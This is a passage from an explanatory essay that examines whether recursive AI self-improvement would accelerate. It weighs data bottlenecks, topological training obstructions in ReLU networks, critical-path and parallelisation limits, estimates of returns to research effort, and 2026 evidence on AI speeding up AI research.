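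Forethought argues that these problems would lengthen every step by a similar proportion. In its example, two successive steps would take 4 months and 1 month without a bottleneck, and 6 months and 1.5 months with one. Progress would be slower but would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of the explosion.

That conclusion depends on the delay shrinking along with the steps. The table extends Forethought's example to four steps, each taking a quarter as long as the one before, and adds a case in which every step also needs a fixed three months of data collection.

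| Step | No delay | Each step takes 50% longer | Each step takes 3 extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 3.06 months |

With the proportional delay, the loop would complete any number of steps within 8 months. With the fixed delay, every step takes more than 3 months, so a hundred steps take over 25 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar general result, that growth can't approach infinity in finite time unless the time per round of the loop rapidly approaches zero.

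The proportional case is more plausible for AI research than for most other work. Forethought points out that AI companies have full access to where AI research happens, and Reed makes an exception for coding because a company like Anthropic is its own customer. An agent can test a new research tool on the same day, while a farmer testing a new crop has to wait for the harvest, however quickly an AI system analyses the results.

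Patel takes the data problem seriously but still forecasts superintelligence by 2030. He has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, and Transformer quotes him as expecting them to need enormous amounts of expert data. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will.

### A limit on pace

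The strong version of Chollet's argument, that no system can improve its own general ability, fails. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to a world with patterns, and the human mind can already learn a huge range of tasks that evolution never prepared it for. The history of science does not support the strong version either, because even if past progress was linear, that would not show that a self-improvement loop with a rapidly growing supply of researchers must also progress linearly.

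The argument still holds in its weaker form, in which the pace of improvement in a field depends on how quickly the system can get results from it. Forethought accepts this dependence in its plan to record people at work, and disputes only how long that would take. The weaker form does not limit what a system can eventually do, and it applies whether the loop changes the scaffold, the weights or the learning rule.

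The effect on pace varies widely between fields. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that self-driving cars followed a similar path of self-play but took decades, because safety limits how quickly developers can learn from each round of testing. A trial of a medicine to slow ageing might take 60 years. A superintelligence could choose better medicines to test, or find an early sign in the blood that predicts the outcome, but someone would still have to check that the prediction was right.

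## The argument from topological bottlenecks

Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies how the parts of a shape connect, regardless of their size or distance. If no bridge joins two islands, a faster car doesn't help anyone drive between them, however close they are. A topological bottleneck on self-improvement would similarly come from how designs or research steps connect, so more speed would not remove it.

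"Topological bottleneck" has no established meaning in research on self-improvement, but two different arguments fit the phrase. The blocked-path argument is that better systems exist but no sequence of small changes leads to them. The longest-chain argument is that some research steps can't start until others are done, so even unlimited help can't finish the work sooner than the longest chain of dependent steps allows.

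### Saddles and holes

The closest published argument is about brains. Li (2026), in *Metric-Topology Factorization*, proves that if a system's possible states form a closed surface with a hole through it, like a doughnut, any smooth landscape on that surface has saddle points, apart from some degenerate cases. A saddle point is level ground that rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. Learning that only moves downhill can stall there before it reaches its goal.

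Li adds two qualifications that matter more for AI training than the theorem itself. First, saddles need not stop a descent. On an upright doughnut, height has one lowest point, two saddles and one highest point, yet a ball rolling downhill reaches the bottom from almost any start, and a small nudge frees it from a saddle. Second, the theorem applies only to a system that can't leave the surface. A network's weights can take any values, and the space of all possible values has no holes, so topology doesn't force saddles to exist there. Training could still confine the weights to a smaller, disconnected set, and in one simple kind of network it does.

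### A neuron that cannot change sign

A ReLU neuron, one of the commonest building blocks of neural networks, computes

*f*(*x*) = *a* × max(0, *w*·*x*)

where *w*·*x* is the sum of the inputs *x*, each multiplied by its input weight, and *a* is the output weight. If the sum is negative, the neuron is off and its output is zero. Otherwise the output has the same sign as *a*.

Gradient flow is an idealised form of training in which the steps are infinitely small, so the weights move along a continuous curve. Let *e* be the rate at which the loss *L* changes with the neuron's output. While the neuron is on, the gradients are

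∂*L*/∂*a* = *e*(*w*·*x*) and ∂*L*/∂*w* = *eax*

Multiplying the first by *a* gives *ea*(*w*·*x*), and so does multiplying the second by *w*. Since each weight moves against its gradient, it follows that

d(*a*²)/d*t* = d|*w*|²/d*t* = −2*ea*(*w*·*x*)

where |*w*| is the length of the list of input weights. The two squares always change at the same rate, so *a*² − |*w*|² stays constant throughout training. The same holds for the average over many examples.

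If *a* starts at 2 and |*w*| at 1, the constant is 3. Then *a*² is always 3 + |*w*|², so |*a*| can never fall below √3, or about 1.73. Because *a* would have to pass through zero to become negative, it stays positive, and no amount of training can reach a target that needs a negative output.

For example, suppose the input is 1, the target is −1 and the loss is half the squared error. From *a* = 2 and *w* = 1, training shrinks *w* to zero, and the neuron switches off with its output stuck at 0. From *a* = 1 and *w* = 2, the neuron starts with the same output, 2, but the constant is −3, so *a* can pass through zero. Training ends at about *a* = −0.55 and *w* = 1.82, whose product is −1. Testing the two neurons' outputs before training could not have shown which one was able to learn the task.

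### Many neurons, many islands

*Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) extended this result to networks with one hidden layer. In a network with several inputs and a single output, a neuron's output weight can't change sign during training if its magnitude starts out larger than the length of the neuron's input weight vector. If there are *m* such neurons, they divide the possible weights into 2ᵐ disconnected regions, and training can't leave the region it starts in.

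Ten stuck neurons give 1,024 regions, but most of these are duplicates because swapping two neurons doesn't change what the network computes. Only the number of negative neurons matters, and with ten neurons that number can take eleven values. In general, *m* stuck neurons give *m* + 1 distinct regions.

The team trained a network with two hidden neurons to compute −(*x*₁ + *x*₂) from 8,000 examples. When both neurons were stuck with positive output weights, the network never came close to the function. When one neuron was free to change sign, it did, and the network learned the function. In a more realistic test, they trained networks of two to nine neurons to classify breast-cancer data, with 100 random starts for each setting. Average test loss fell as the number of free neurons rose, and this number mattered more than their share of the network.

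This shows that gradient training can be unable to reach some solutions, but only under narrow conditions. If a neuron feeds two outputs, its two output weights form an arrow in a plane. The arrow can rotate to point the opposite way without shrinking to zero, so the barrier disappears. Nurisso and colleagues prove that the barrier is absent whenever a network of this type has more than one input and more than one output. A language model has thousands of outputs, one for each word or piece of a word it could produce next, but it also has many layers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

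Extra neurons help too. If ten stuck neurons start with random signs, the chance that none is negative is one in 1,024. The usual initialisation methods also make stuck neurons very rare in wide networks. A developer can rule them out by making every neuron's input weights larger in norm than its output weight.

Real training also takes steps of finite size, which can break the conservation law. A step of size *h* changes *a*² − |*w*|² by *h*² times the difference between the two squared gradients. In the example starting from *a* = 2 and *w* = 1, the gradients are 3 and 6, so the first step changes this quantity by −27*h*². It barely changes with *h* = 0.01. With *h* = 0.1 it falls from 3 to 2.73, but the neuron still switches off at the third step. A step of 0.7 takes *a* across the barrier to −0.1, but it also takes *w* to −3.2, so the neuron now responds only to negative inputs.

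The law also fails for Adam, which uses earlier gradients too. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, breaks the law only in part. Under gradient flow, it shrinks *a*² − |*w*|² exponentially but never changes its sign, so the barrier gets lower but doesn't disappear.

### Neurons that merge but never split

A broader result covers many architectures and optimisers, including Adam. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its weights and study how training moves these points. Two identical neurons receive identical updates, so they stay identical. If the update rule is also smooth, neurons that are close together must move in nearly the same way. One step of size *η* multiplies the distance between any two neurons by a factor between (1 − *ηK*) and (1 + *ηK*), where *K* measures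 how sharply the updates change as the weights change. For gradient descent, *K* is the largest curvature of the loss.

If *K* is 20, the critical step size is 1/20, or 0.05. With a step size of 0.03, two neurons at a distance of 1 are between 0.4 and 1.6 apart after one step, so they can't merge. With a step size of 0.06, the lower limit drops below zero, so they can. Gradient descent can converge to a minimum with this curvature at any step size below 0.1, so training with a step size between 0.05 and 0.1 can be stable and still merge neurons.

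Below the critical step size, training keeps every topological feature of the cloud. For a network with a finite number of separate neurons, this means only that the neurons stay separate. They can still move a long way, and the theorem does not rule out their reaching a good solution.

Above the critical step size, neurons can merge but can't separate again. Two merged neurons act as one, so the network loses capacity. Yang and colleagues describe this as simplification, which may be useful if the network was too complicated for its data. If a loop retrained the same network for years with large steps, the network might gradually lose capacity it later needed, and more training of the same kind would not restore it. Adding a little random noise to one of the merged neurons, though, would separate them at once.

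### Edits that open a path

An agent that edits code can add noise, but it can also change the network's architecture, and a barrier inside one architecture may not exist in another. Wang and colleagues point out that changing a network's wiring, depth or width alters the family of predictors being searched, while a new update rule or training schedule usually does not.

Sometimes the agent can make the edit without lowering any test score. If the stuck neuron has *a* = 2 and *w* = 1, for example, the agent could add a second neuron with *a* = 0 and *w* = 1. The second neuron contributes nothing at first, so the network's output doesn't change. But the new neuron's constant is −1, so its output weight can move either way, and gradient training makes it negative and reaches the target. The agent could also double *w* and halve *a* in the original neuron, which keeps its output at 2 and lets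 *a* change sign.

In this example, gradient training alone would have stayed stuck and code edits alone would have required guessing the final weights, but the two together solve the problem easily. Learning rules are similar, because meta-gradients can tune a rule's settings but adding a missing component takes a code edit.

Other edits are harder to make without a temporary loss. A new architecture often can't use the old one's trained weights, so after a day of training it will do worse than a predecessor that trained for three months. A loop that compares them at that point will reject the new architecture. Giving both the same short training run is fairer, but some designs do better only at large scale, and others lose their advantage there, as the learned optimisers did.

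### Designs that score worse on the way

A search landscape is deceptive if following the score leads away from the best design. Suppose an agent scores 0.60 and could reach 0.80 with three edits, but the first lowers its score to 0.50 and the second to 0.45. A loop that tries one edit at a time and keeps only improvements will reject the first edit, so it will never reach 0.80 by this route.

The loop could make all three edits at once, but it is much less likely to do so by luck. If each right edit appears in one attempt in 50, all three appear together in only one in 125,000. If each edit had raised the score by itself, the loop could have kept them one by one and would have needed about 150 attempts on average. A designer that understands why the three edits belong together doesn't depend on luck, so a more capable model can cross gaps that stop a weaker one.

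An archive is another way to get past a bottleneck. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its weaker versions and sometimes builds on them instead of on the current best, because its selection rule favours agents with few children.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses the system's public logs to examine how much of its progress came from well-aimed edits. For most edits, the system had picked one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random and shown it to the model that proposes changes. If the proposals responded to the failure, the resulting agent should have solved that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. It solved the chosen task in 12 of 145 cases, compared with about 16 expected by chance. A typical edit in the main run fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six.

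With effects like these, most of the improvement has to come from selection. The best score in 80 rounds was 23.3% without the archive, against 50% with it. He then simulated the system with edits that had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones. The median best score was 51%, so selection among undirected edits would be enough to explain the result. However, the simulation's settings came from the same logs, and it does not rule out other explanations.

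He found no sign that higher-scoring agents made more valuable edits. This weakens the earlier evidence that better agents are better improvers, which was that the system does worse when the original agent makes all the edits. That result may instead be because agents that edited themselves produced working successors more often, which would give selection more to choose from.

Every version on the path also has to remain able to edit itself, or at least leave behind a saved version that can. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* compares self-improving AI with John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines, which need a minimum complexity to make copies that don't degenerate. Below a similar threshold, improvement might stay partial or depend on outside help. This requirement is a bottleneck only for a loop that runs without human help, since an engineer can repair a broken agent or restore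 an old one.

It is unclear how common deceptive landscapes are in AI research. The transformer was less of a leap than it looks, because its central mechanism, attention, had already improved translation systems three years earlier as an addition to older networks. The human brain evolved through small changes, and each intermediate animal had to be viable, so a route of small, viable steps to human intelligence exists in at least one design space. Neither example shows that such a route continues past the transformer or past human intelligence.

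A self-improvement loop stuck at a bottleneck would also appear to have reached its limit until it got through. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* makes a related case for sudden jumps, based on a simulated AI that searches for stronger optimisation algorithms.

### The longest chain

A loop with unlimited parallel computing wouldn't need a path, because it could build every possible design and keep the best. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) shows why this is impossible. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Any real search has to use the results of earlier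 trials to choose later ones, and that takes time.

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. An experiment might need two days of planning, three of programming, five of data preparation, ten of running and two of analysis. Programming and data preparation can happen at the same time, but the other steps must be done in sequence. The work adds up to 22 days, and the critical path is 2 + 5 + 10 + 2 = 19 days. More staff can't finish the experiment sooner unless they shorten one of those four steps.

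Instant programming would save no time, because preparing the data would still take five days. Cutting data preparation from five days to one would save only two days, because programming would then be the slower step. Halving the training run would save five days. The benefit of faster AI researchers therefore depends on which steps they speed up.

#### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *S* times as fast, then

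speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*S*)

If 10% of the work is strictly serial and can't go any faster, *f* is 0.9.

| Speed-up of the other 90% | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times |

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies this formula to science. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster and the rest, including steps such as peer review, takes as long as before, the whole gets done only about 65% faster. The essay concedes that the calculation is simplistic, because it treats the bottlenecks as fixed.

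That assumption matters a great deal. If AI learns to do half of the remaining 10%, the cap rises from ten to twenty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into an economic model, in which the most research that people and unlimited computing could do together is

*R*_max = *L*(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

*L* is the amount of human labour, and *α* is the level of AI capability, which can be read as the share of research tasks that AI can do. *σ* measures how well extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. If extra work can't make up for it at all, *σ* is 0 and the formula matches Amdahl's law. The maximum is then 10*L* when AI can do 90% of the tasks and 100*L* when it can do 99%. If *σ* is 0.5, the maximum is 100*L* when AI can do 90%.

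More capable AI raises this maximum but doesn't supply the labour needed to approach it. Supplying that labour also requires AI to run on less compute, so that the same computers can run more automated researchers. In the model, progress can't keep accelerating if the number of automated researchers stays fixed.

### How many researchers can work at once

Automation can remove human bottlenecks of this kind, but an experiment that needs the result of an earlier one still has to wait for it. In July 2026, Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued that standard models of an intelligence explosion leave out this constraint.

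Those models do account for duplicated work and coordination problems when many researchers work at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the usual method, which is to raise the number of researchers to a power *λ* of at most 1. With *λ* = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. Each extra researcher adds less, but the speed of progress has no upper limit as their number grows.

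Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. He calls such aids "parallelization technology" and proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the technology for dividing and combining their work.

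The earlier example shows the difference this makes. The first advance takes 12 months, and each later one needs twice as much research as the one before. Suppose each advance now allows four times as many AI researchers to run. At the start, the number who can usefully work at once equals the number available.

| Each advance multiplies the number who can usefully work at once by | Second advance | Third | Fourth |
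|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |

These rows correspond to Trammell's three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If it falls somewhat behind, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If the technology improves only enough to offset the growing difficulty of research, growth may be faster than before automation but doesn't keep accelerating.

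Past data can't settle which case applies. If the quality of AI algorithms has grown more slowly than the research effort behind it, neither the standard models nor Trammell's predicts an explosion. If it has grown faster, the standard models predict an explosion, but the outcome in Trammell's model also depends on how quickly research becomes easier to divide. History offers little evidence about the limit on dividing research, because there have rarely been enough researchers for it to matter.

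#### Replies to the parallelisation argument

AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read their code and experiment logs immediately, without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but points out that the number would still be finite.

Automation could also speed up research without adding researchers. Each AI system could get better at choosing experiments, which would remove some steps from the chain. The copies could also become more varied. They currently share many biases, which Trammell calls a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, but he expects further training to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

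The chain can also get shorter. Older language networks read a text one word at a time, so a 1,000-word passage took 1,000 steps in a row. During training, a transformer processes all the words at once in each of its layers, which let developers use far more chips on the same run. AI research produced that improvement, and automated researchers could look for others like it. Some delays will be harder to remove, because each update in a long training run starts from the result of the one before.

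*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as a separate quantity, alongside how much improvements in AI speed up research and how quickly further improvements get harder. The delay is the full time between an improvement in AI and the resulting faster research. A laboratory could therefore have a strong feedback loop whose effects appear only slowly.

In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Trammell also warns against extending the standard growth models far beyond observed conditions, partly because real research is hard to divide. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same fixed period. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with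 better coordination tools. Until someone runs such experiments, any estimate of the delay's size is a guess. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

Adding more agents would help distinguish the two kinds of bottleneck. A loop limited by its longest chain of steps would keep improving at much the same pace, while a loop limited by a blocked path would stay where it was until an agent found a new kind of change. Neither bottleneck sets a ceiling below superintelligence. A long chain of steps only delays the result. A blocked path could prevent it, but only if every other route were also closed, including new architectures, new learning rules and help from people. The existing theorems close only a few routes in simple networks.

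## When AI systems build their successors

According to the frozen-model argument, no scaffold can take a system past *V*\*(*W*), the ultimate ceiling for its weights *W*. This doesn't directly limit a successor loop, because each generation has new weights and therefore a new ceiling. Suppose a model with a ceiling of 0.92 finds a better way to train its successor, whose ceiling is 0.95. The first model can do this without passing its own ceiling, as long as it is good enough at research to find the improvement.

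The older model's limits still matter indirectly, because if it can't find any improvements, its successor has nothing to build on. Each generation also faces harder problems, since its predecessors have already made the easier improvements. Continued progress therefore depends on whether each model makes its successor capable enough to solve them.

In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that found a 23% faster version of a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models. The kernel is a low-level program that multiplies large tables of numbers. The faster version cut Gemini's training time by 1%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites this saving as an example of AI speeding up AI research. The two figures imply that the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time. A language model had helped to train its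 successor, but a 1% saving would shorten a three-month training run by less than a day.

### The returns to research effort

Later models do far more of the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates how large an automated workforce could become. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

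Whether such a workforce would make progress accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Each doubling of total effort therefore multiplies research capacity by 2ʳ.

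However, each doubling takes twice as much new work as the last. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years takes another 100, and going from 200 to 400 takes another 200. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens when *r* is above or below 1, if the first doubling takes 12 months.

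| Doubling of total effort | Time at *r* = 0.7 | Capacity afterwards | Time at *r* = 1.3 | Capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.6 times | 12 months | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 2.6 times | 9.7 months | 6.1 times |
| 3 | 18.2 months | 4.3 times | 7.9 months | 14.9 times |
| 4 | 22.4 months | 7.0 times | 6.4 months | 36.8 times |
| 5 | 27.6 months | 11.3 times | 5.2 months | 90.5 times |

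At *r* = 0.7, five doublings take almost eight years. Percentage growth keeps slowing, but research capacity eventually passes any given level, so an *r* below 1 is an argument against acceleration but not evidence of a ceiling. At *r* = 1.3, five doublings take about three and a half years, and infinitely many would fit into 64 months.

Chan and colleagues write the same condition as an equation for the growth of software quality *A*:

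d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *A*, and the percentage growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). This rate rises over time only if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

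#### What the estimates show

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate *r* in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1. In one of those areas, it runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues average the results to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about 17 months of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

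The average *λ* of 1.40 is a reason for caution, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The standard models cap *λ* at 1 to allow for duplicated work. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate, although a new estimate of *λ* would probably change *β* too.

One likely cause is that compute grew quickly while the number of researchers was also growing. Chan and colleagues warn that an estimate may count gains from compute as the work of researchers, which would make *r* too high for a loop with fixed compute. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better scaffolds, which would make *r* too low.

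*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates *r* separately for capability and efficiency, because progress accelerates in its model only if both improve. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The lower one determines whether progress accelerates, and 1.07 is barely above the threshold. The plausible range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated in 49% of all simulations, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how quickly AI models get cheaper to run would therefore help more than better data on anything else in the paper's model.

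### Can researchers replace compute?

Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more computers, the extra researchers might design cleverer, smaller experiments or just wait for computer time.

Economists describe these possibilities with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Whitfill and Wu combine research compute *K* and research labour *L* into research effort *F*:

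*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *γ* is the weight on compute. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If *σ* is below 1, research effort can't rise above a limit that the compute sets.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, compute is fixed, and labour grows a thousandfold. With *σ* = 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. With *σ* = 0.5, it only doubles, and no amount of extra labour could raise it further. With *σ* = 0, it doesn't rise at all.

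To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between labour and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use 2% more compute per employee, *σ* is 2. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can replace compute fairly easily.

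Whitfill and Wu's second estimate of *σ* was −0.10, with compute measured by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. When training runs become ten times larger, each experiment needs ten times as much compute, so the same computers can run only a tenth as many. A negative *σ* is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all. Faster progress would then require *β* to be negative, so that ideas got easier to find as AI improved. In that case even a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

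The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. If the first estimate were correct, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed it, but it did.

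More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the second version. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also allow a better leading model for the same compute, and near-frontier experiments have to keep up with that model. Better prediction from small experiments could help. If researchers can learn from a run one-thousandth the size of the leading model, the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed advantage of this kind would not change the condition for an explosion, but one that kept growing as AI improved might. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that nobody knows how far this will go.

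### How short can a generation get?

At *r* = 1.3, the simple model reaches infinity after 64 months. Mathematicians call this a vertical asymptote. In August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord showed that it depends on an assumption that progress is continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he models the loop in steps instead, since a new model can't contribute to research until someone has designed and trained it. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, *T*ₙ. If *A*ₙ is capability after *n* generations, growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if both of these conditions hold:

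1. The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite.
2. *A*ₙ eventually passes every fixed level.

Generations that start at 12 months and halve each time meet the first condition. The condition fails if the *n*th generation takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), because the total time grows without limit even though the generation times shrink toward zero. It also fails if there is any minimum generation time, however much each generation improves on the last.

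Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from three months to about 11 days, while the generation time stays the same. This growth has no vertical asymptote, but capability still rises 32,768-fold in a year. Ord's result therefore rules out a vertical asymptote, but it doesn't show that progress would be slow or safe. As he points out, even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade's progress every year.

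Generation times seem unlikely to approach zero. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more, though companies can also improve an existing model repeatedly with shorter rounds of training. Loops that change only the scaffold can take seconds, but Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays fixed, which is consistent with the experiments on frozen models. He thinks the most plausible course is that growth accelerates while generations get shorter, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate once they can't get any shorter, and then levels off.

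### Harder ideas and lossy loops

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the best-known example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

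That finding is compatible with a high *r*. Over the same four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an *r* of around 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but progress would have accelerated if denser chips had supplied the researchers. This estimate is too high for a loop with fixed compute, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's measure of research effort includes spending on equipment as well as labour.

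Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought much slower growth in intelligence, as with the roughly linear rise in the ratings of chess programs. But whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the scale. Gaining 400 Elo points multiplies a program's odds against the same opponent by ten, so if it gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds rise exponentially. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description of progress in chess is best.

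Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is harder to answer. An estimate of *r* from past data doesn't show that *r* will stay above 1 when millions of AI systems are doing research. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that no one knows how much progress is possible before then.

#### Lambert's objection

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepts that AI is improving AI. His essay for Interconnects, *Lossy self-improvement*, disputes that the loop can run without losing efficiency. He expects losses from three sources:

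- **Narrow targets.** Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as the error on a test set. A leading model has to improve on many measures at once, and Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together.
- **Too many agents.** One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents. Some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to suggest the same solutions.
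- **Limited resources.** People will continue to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. Lambert considers this the smallest of the three.

The second source of loss could shrink if agents managed other agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes agents that already delegate hours of work to one another. Some evidence also suggests that good research judgement may not remain with people. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

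Losses from friction don't rule out acceleration either. If *r* were 2 without friction, and friction reduced it by a third, *r* would still be 1.33. Lambert's prediction of roughly linear progress requires the losses to be large enough, or to grow fast enough, to prevent acceleration. He gives good reasons to expect friction but doesn't measure it.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

The evidence from 2026 bears on three separate claims: that AI speeds up research, that the speed-up grows with each new model, and that the process can continue without people. The first has much more support than the others.

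Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe AI-led work as work that AI completed on its own with only high-level human supervision, and put the share at 1% in March. Anthropic's own models rated Claude's share of the work, so the estimate depends on how accurate those ratings are.

The share of work that AI does is also different from the speed-up it provides. If AI instantly did 26% of a fixed amount of work, the speed-up would be 1.35 times under Amdahl's law. The real effect could be smaller if people spend time checking the results, or larger if AI does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

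AI systems can also complete longer tasks than before. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take seconds. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continued, AI systems would complete projects that take people several months by mid-2028.

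An agent that completes a task half the time is far from reliable. If a project required ten such tasks to each succeed on the first attempt, the agent would complete it about once in 1,000 tries. Chan and colleagues also note that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work more productive.

Measures of output can exaggerate the effect of AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines of code and not their quality.

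#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence for an overall speed-up also comes from METR, whose estimate Salvaggio described. METR published the full study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free but did not pay for the study.

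METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a program or a person can clearly tell whether the answer is right.

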